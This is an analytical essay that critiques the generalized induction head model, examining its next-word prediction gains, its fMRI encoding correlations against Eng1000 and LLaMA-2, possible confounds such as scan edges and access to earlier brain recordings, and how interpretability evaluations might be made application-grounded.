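Evidence that an explanation is useful has to come from people doing a task they care about, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation. For example, neuroscientists could read several new passages and predict which will most increase a brain region's response. One group would get the model's explanation of that region, and another would get only the model's numerical predictions. A third group should get an explanation of a different region, because any plausible text might make people think harder about the question.

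The results would need careful interpretation, because neuroscientists who trust a faithful explanation of a model that is wrong about the region will do worse than those without the explanation. A task about the model itself avoids this problem. For example, researchers could hide a fault in an encoding pipeline and compare how many people find it, and how quickly, with readable and unreadable features.

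The scan-edge confound was a real fault of this kind, and readable code helped researchers identify it. This is better evidence that readable code is useful than any correlation would be. But it is only one case, and no comparison group looked for the same fault using hidden states.

### Finding out whether it is true of the brain

An explanation can be faithful to the model and useful for predicting it but still be wrong about the voxel. Researchers have to test the explanation on passages written to separate the proposed property from others that usually accompany it, as in generative causal testing. They also have to specify beforehand what response would count against the explanation. Otherwise, they can mistakenly confirm "birthdays" as the explanation for a region that responds to social gatherings instead.

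### What the correlation can and cannot decide

Calculating a voxel correlation does not involve any explanation of the model. Suppose someone swaps the labels of two Eng1000 features, so that the column for co-occurrence with "house" is labeled "doctor" and vice versa. Every prediction and correlation stays the same, but a person who reads the weights will now reach false conclusions about what the voxel responds to. Replacing all 985 names with serial numbers would also leave the score unchanged, but a reader could no longer tell what the weights mean.

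The score is therefore direct evidence only for the claim about accuracy, though it also provides some indirect evidence about the brain. A feature space that fails to predict a reliable voxel despite plenty of data is probably a poor account of that voxel. A high score is less informative when features are correlated, as places and buildings are.

### How the generalized induction head predicts words

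The generalized induction head is an example of how these claims can get mixed up. *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a readable model for predicting the next word. An earlier version, *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2024), called the model Induction-Gram. Both names refer to induction heads, which are transformer components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the predicted probability of the word that followed it.

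The simplest part of the model does this by exact matching. If a text has introduced someone as "Ilse Brandt" and the latest word is "Ilse", the model finds the earlier "Ilse" and predicts "Brandt". Longer matches are usually more reliable, because five matching words narrow down the continuation more than one does. An n-gram model uses the same principle, predicting the next word by counting which words followed the same short sequence elsewhere.

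Exact matching fails when the wording changes. "She unlocked the" and "he pushed open the" share only one word, though "door" is likely after either. The generalized induction head therefore also uses fuzzy matching, in which a neural network rates two passages as similar if similar words are likely to come next. Suppose the head finds three earlier passages with similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the words after them were "door", "door" and "window". Weighting each word by its passage's similarity gives "door" a probability of 0.9 and "window" 0.1.

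A person can trace such a prediction to the passages that produced it, which is impossible with an ordinary language model. They can check that the passages exist, that "door" followed two of them and that the weights add up. The model is transparent only from the similarities onwards, because a person can't follow how the neural network arrived at a similarity of 0.6, much as they can't follow how the answers in QA-Emb were produced.

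Kim and colleagues report that their model improved next-word prediction by up to 25 percentage points over readable baselines, a large gain, although that figure comes from the most favourable comparison. They describe the gap to black-box language models as much narrower, but some gap remains. For next-word prediction, this is good evidence that making a model readable can sacrifice less accuracy than it did with older n-gram models.

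### Matching moments in a scan

For fMRI, the model finds an earlier moment in the story when the predicted next word was similar, and retrieves the changes in brain activity that the scanner recorded after that moment. Kim and colleagues add these changes to Eng1000 as extra features, and the regression estimates their weights.

Suppose that two minutes into a story the speaker says "and then she picked up the", and a language model predicts "phone" as the next word. Five minutes in, the speaker says "so I reached for the", and the model predicts "phone" again. If activity in some voxels rose after the first phrase, the extra features record that rise, and the regression can use them to predict another rise after the second. The match depends only on the model's predictions, so the speaker need not have said "phone" either time.

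With Eng1000 alone, a large weight corresponds to a word, such as "house". The extra features are records of brain activity, so a large weight on one of them means that the voxel tends to change as the brain did after the matching moment. A researcher can look up that moment and compare the two passages, which a hidden state doesn't allow. But the passages about reaching for a phone share hand movements, household objects and the grammar of the phrase, among other things. The weight doesn't show which of these the voxel responds to, so the researcher still has to propose an explanation and test it.

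### The size of the gain

Kim and colleagues compared their model with Eng1000 alone, with a version that used random earlier moments instead of matching ones, and with features from LLaMA-2, a black-box language model that Meta released in 2023. The table gives their average correlations, and beside each the difference when the score is subtracted from that of the generalized induction head:

| Features | All voxels | Induction head's advantage | Best 10% of voxels | Induction head's advantage |
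|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eng1000 | 0.072 | 0.015 (21%) | 0.220 | 0.045 (20%) |
| Random matching | 0.069 | 0.018 (26%) | 0.197 | 0.068 (35%) |
| Generalized induction head | 0.087 | – | 0.265 | – |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.096 | −0.009 (−9%) | 0.268 | −0.003 (−1%) |

The 20% improvement claimed in the abstract is the gain over Eng1000. The figure is correct for both groups of voxels, but the average correlation rises by only 0.015 across all voxels and by 0.045 in the best tenth. Squaring the average correlations gives roughly the share of variance explained, which rises from about 0.5% to 0.8% across all voxels and from about 4.8% to 7.0% in the best tenth.

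Random matching scored below Eng1000, by 0.003 over all voxels and by 0.023 in the best tenth. Random brain changes carry little useful information, and the regression fits some of their noise. The induction head's 0.068 lead over random matching in the best tenth is therefore the sum of its 0.045 gain over Eng1000 and the 0.023 loss from adding random features to Eng1000. Eng1000 alone is the better baseline for measuring how much a researcher gains by adopting the new model.

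The induction head nearly ties with LLaMA-2 only in the best-predicted tenth of voxels. Subtracting that tenth from the overall average leaves an average for the other voxels of about 0.056 for Eng1000, 0.067 for the induction head and 0.077 for LLaMA-2. The induction head therefore closes 94% of the gap between Eng1000 and LLaMA-2 in the best tenth, but only about 55% in the rest. The first figure supports the claim that readability sacrifices almost no predictive performance, but the second is equally valid and shows a larger loss.

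### An input that the other models lack

The comparison with LLaMA-2 is uneven because the generalized induction head receives previously recorded brain responses as well as text, while Eng1000 and LLaMA-2 receive only text. Part of the induction head's advantage over Eng1000 could therefore come from having brain data, regardless of how well its matching rule works.

A model that is given earlier fMRI images as well as the text can predict responses better than a text-only model without having a better account of language. This is because some of the noise that limits a text-only model lasts for a while within one hearing, for instance when a listener becomes drowsy. Suppose 4% of a voxel's variance is repeatable, and another 10% comes from fluctuations that earlier images can predict. The best text-only model would reach a correlation of √0.04, or 0.2, while a model that also had the earlier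 images could reach √0.14, or 0.37. Averaging several hearings would shrink this advantage but might not remove it.

Kim and colleagues use changes in the response instead of its level, which should limit the problem. If a voxel drifts upwards by 0.01 standard deviations per image, its level rises by one standard deviation over 100 images, but the drift adds only 0.01 to the change between one image and the next. Slow drift would therefore add little to the features, but faster fluctuations, such as those from head motion or breathing, would remain.

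Two further baselines would make the inputs more equal. One would add the same matched brain changes to LLaMA-2, to test whether the black box again predicts better. The other would add the most recent brain changes to Eng1000 without any text matching. If that did as well as the induction head, the benefit would come from recent brain activity rather than from matching passages.

The extra input also limits how researchers can use the model. For example, SASC, one of the main tools for explaining voxels, needs an encoding model that gives a prediction for any short phrase. The generalized induction head can't do this for a phrase with no earlier recording to match, so this readable model is harder to use with SASC than LLaMA-2 is.

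### What random matching controls for

Random matching is a sensible control because it adds the same kind of features as the real version, taken from the same sort of recordings. It did worse than Eng1000, but should have done better if any brain data improved the prediction or if more features always raised the score. The benefit therefore depends on which earlier moment the model selects.

A moment may be useful for reasons other than its predicted next word, since moments with similar expected words also tend to share a topic, a sentence structure and perhaps a speaking rate. Researchers could test this by matching moments on something else, such as the similarity of their Eng1000 features. If those matches worked equally well, the next-word prediction would be unnecessary. Antonello and Huth showed with German translation that features can predict the brain well for reasons unrelated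 to the task that produced them.

Matching moments may also be closer in time than random ones to the moment being predicted. A storyteller who describes a hospital visit will use related words for a minute or two, so the best match for a sentence about the hospital may be quite recent. Brain images close in time resemble each other whatever the person hears, so text matching could predict better than random selection for reasons unrelated to the text. A stricter control would pick random moments at the same distances in time as the real matches. Researchers could also exclude matches from the previous half minute, so that the response to the matched passage doesn't overlap with the one they want to predict.

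In their appendix, Kim and colleagues report that an earlier study prepared the recordings by removing 20 seconds from each end of every run. Mehta and colleagues later advised removing 80 seconds. Without further trimming, the data would still contain about a minute at each end in which responses can drift over the course of the scan.

The gain may still be real, because the other models in the comparison faced the same scan edges, and using changes in the response removes much of any slow trend. But responses fall quickly in the first few images, and a sentence near the start of a story can only match earlier moments, which are even closer to the start. Whether this helps the induction head more than Eng1000 has to be tested. Rescoring the existing predictions without the first and last 80 seconds would be a quick check, and refitting on trimmed training stories would be a better one. Kim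 and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers can do both.

### One participant and two test stories

All the fMRI scores come from one participant and two test stories, so even if the result is accurate for that person, it may be a poor guide to other people. When Benara and colleagues compared QA-Emb with Eng1000, the gain was 5% in one participant and 29% in another. A 20% gain in a single person falls within that range, so it can't establish whether the generalized induction head's typical gain is 5%, 20% or 30%.

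The difference from LLaMA-2 in the best voxels is even harder to interpret because it is only 0.003 and, with one participant, can't be compared with variation between people.

The choice of stories could matter more for this model than for most. It finds earlier moments that resemble the present one, so it should do well when a speaker keeps returning to the same people and places. In a story that changes setting quickly, good matches would be rare, and the features might come closer to random matching. Two stories are too few to estimate how much the gain varies with repetition. Researchers could measure the quality of the best match at each moment and check whether the model's advantage over Eng1000 grows with it. A clear relationship across many stories would support the proposed mechanism much better than a higher average score.

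The evidence on accuracy is therefore promising but incomplete. In one person, a partly readable model with access to earlier brain recordings predicted fMRI responses better than Eng1000 and somewhat worse than LLaMA-2. The paper's figures don't show how much accuracy the model lost by being readable and how much it gained from the recordings.

### The generated descriptions

Kim and colleagues also go beyond prediction scores by using generated descriptions to interpret their fMRI results. When they tested these descriptions, accuracy was 61% (p = 0.032). This test involves the content of an explanation, so it is closer to an interpretability result than any of the correlations.

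But the effect is small. If guessing would be right half the time, 61% accuracy means 11 more correct answers per hundred than guessing. If the judgements were independent, a p-value of 0.032 would correspond to roughly 75 to 105 judgements, depending on whether the test was one-sided or two-sided. With that few, the true accuracy could plausibly be between barely above 50% and about 70%. The p-value makes pure guessing an unlikely explanation, but at 61% accuracy the descriptions would still be wrong about four times in ten.

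The prompts in the appendix suggest that the descriptions were written from and tested on the same two stories. If so, the test is easier to pass than it looks. Suppose one of the stories is about a wedding, and a region responds strongly during the ceremony. A description such as "family celebrations" will fit those passages well even if the region was responding to crowds, music or the speaker's excitement. Testing the description on a third story would be more likely to reveal such a mistake, and testing it on passages written to include weddings without crowds and crowds without weddings would be more likely still.

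Even 61% on new stories would not show whether the descriptions are faithful to the model, the brain, or both. A description could match the brain's responses but misrepresent why the model makes its predictions. Researchers would need to test whether each description predicts the model's output for new text and whether it predicts the measured brain response.

### Does a real scientific problem make the test a better one?

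Kim and colleagues tested their model on fMRI partly because, they argue, working on a real problem in neuroscience avoids the pitfalls of judging interpretability in the abstract. They cite two papers on those pitfalls. In one, Doshi-Velez and Kim (a different Kim) warn against claims of interpretability that no one has tested in use. The other is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues (2018).

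Adebayo and colleagues studied methods that map which parts of an image supposedly led a neural network to its answer. When they erased what the network had learned by replacing its trained weights with random ones, some of the methods still produced almost the same maps. Those maps had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which are in the image regardless of what the network has learned. People who judged the methods by eye would have preferred explanations that had little to do with the model.

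The argument is strong for neuroscience. Someone who only wants to predict the next word of a text can use the most accurate language model and ignore how it works. A neuroscientist who did the same with voxel responses would then have two systems to explain, the brain and the model. Mehta and colleagues similarly describe neuroscience as a field in which trustworthy interpretation is often "itself the end goal". Singh and Gao co-wrote both papers, so this is a fuller statement of the same view, not independent support for it.

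Brain data also let researchers test an explanation instead of only judging it by eye. They can write new passages and scan someone to see whether the explanation holds. In generative causal testing, an appealing explanation for the "surprise" voxel failed this test. Accuracy matters too, because there is little point in studying the features of a model that predicts nothing. A readable model has to reach a reasonable score before it is worth anyone's time to read it.

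Kim and colleagues measured prediction, and their fMRI scores would be the same if no one could interpret the model at all. Of the four sets of features, LLaMA-2's score highest, although no one understands them. A measure of how well a model explains the brain should not automatically favour such a model. The field's goal is explanation, but anything that improves prediction raises the score, including artefacts such as the scan-edge confound.

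An application-grounded evaluation would compare what a neuroscientist learns about language in the brain from reading the model with what the same person would have learned from Eng1000. The correlations involve no such reader or comparison, so this evaluation is also not application-grounded, even though it uses data from a real science.

The pitfall that Adebayo and colleagues identified can also arise in neuroscience. A language model can write a fluent description of almost any set of passages, so if researchers shuffled the brain responses in time, some of the resulting descriptions would probably sound as sensible as those from the real responses. Random matching is a useful check of the predictor because it shows that the score depends on which earlier moment is chosen. The descriptions need a similar check, in which researchers could generate them from both real and shuffled responses,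 mix the two sets, and test them on new stories. Only the margin by which the descriptions from real responses did better would count as evidence for them.

The evidence supports a modest reading of the paper, within the limits of one participant. In this reading, neuroscience is the motive for building a readable model, and the correlations show that such a model predicts well enough to be worth studying. But Kim and colleagues also write in their abstract that the model "offers insights into the language selectivity of the brain", meaning which parts respond to which kinds of language. The correlations don't show this, so the claim depends on the descriptions, and the test of the descriptions is the weakest part of the fMRI evidence.

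Neuroscience could still test whether an interpretable model helps scientists explain the brain. Researchers could show a group of neuroscientists the matched passages that most improved the prediction in some region, and ask each of them to write down what the region responds to. A second group would do the same with Eng1000's weights, and a third with the passages for which LLaMA-2 predicts the highest responses. The researchers would then turn every proposal into new passages, matched for length and word frequency, and play them to people in the scanner. If the first group's proposals predicted the measured responses more often than the other groups' did, the generalized induction head would have helped scientists explain what the region responds to. LLaMA-2 could also win this comparison, but only by helping people understand the brain.
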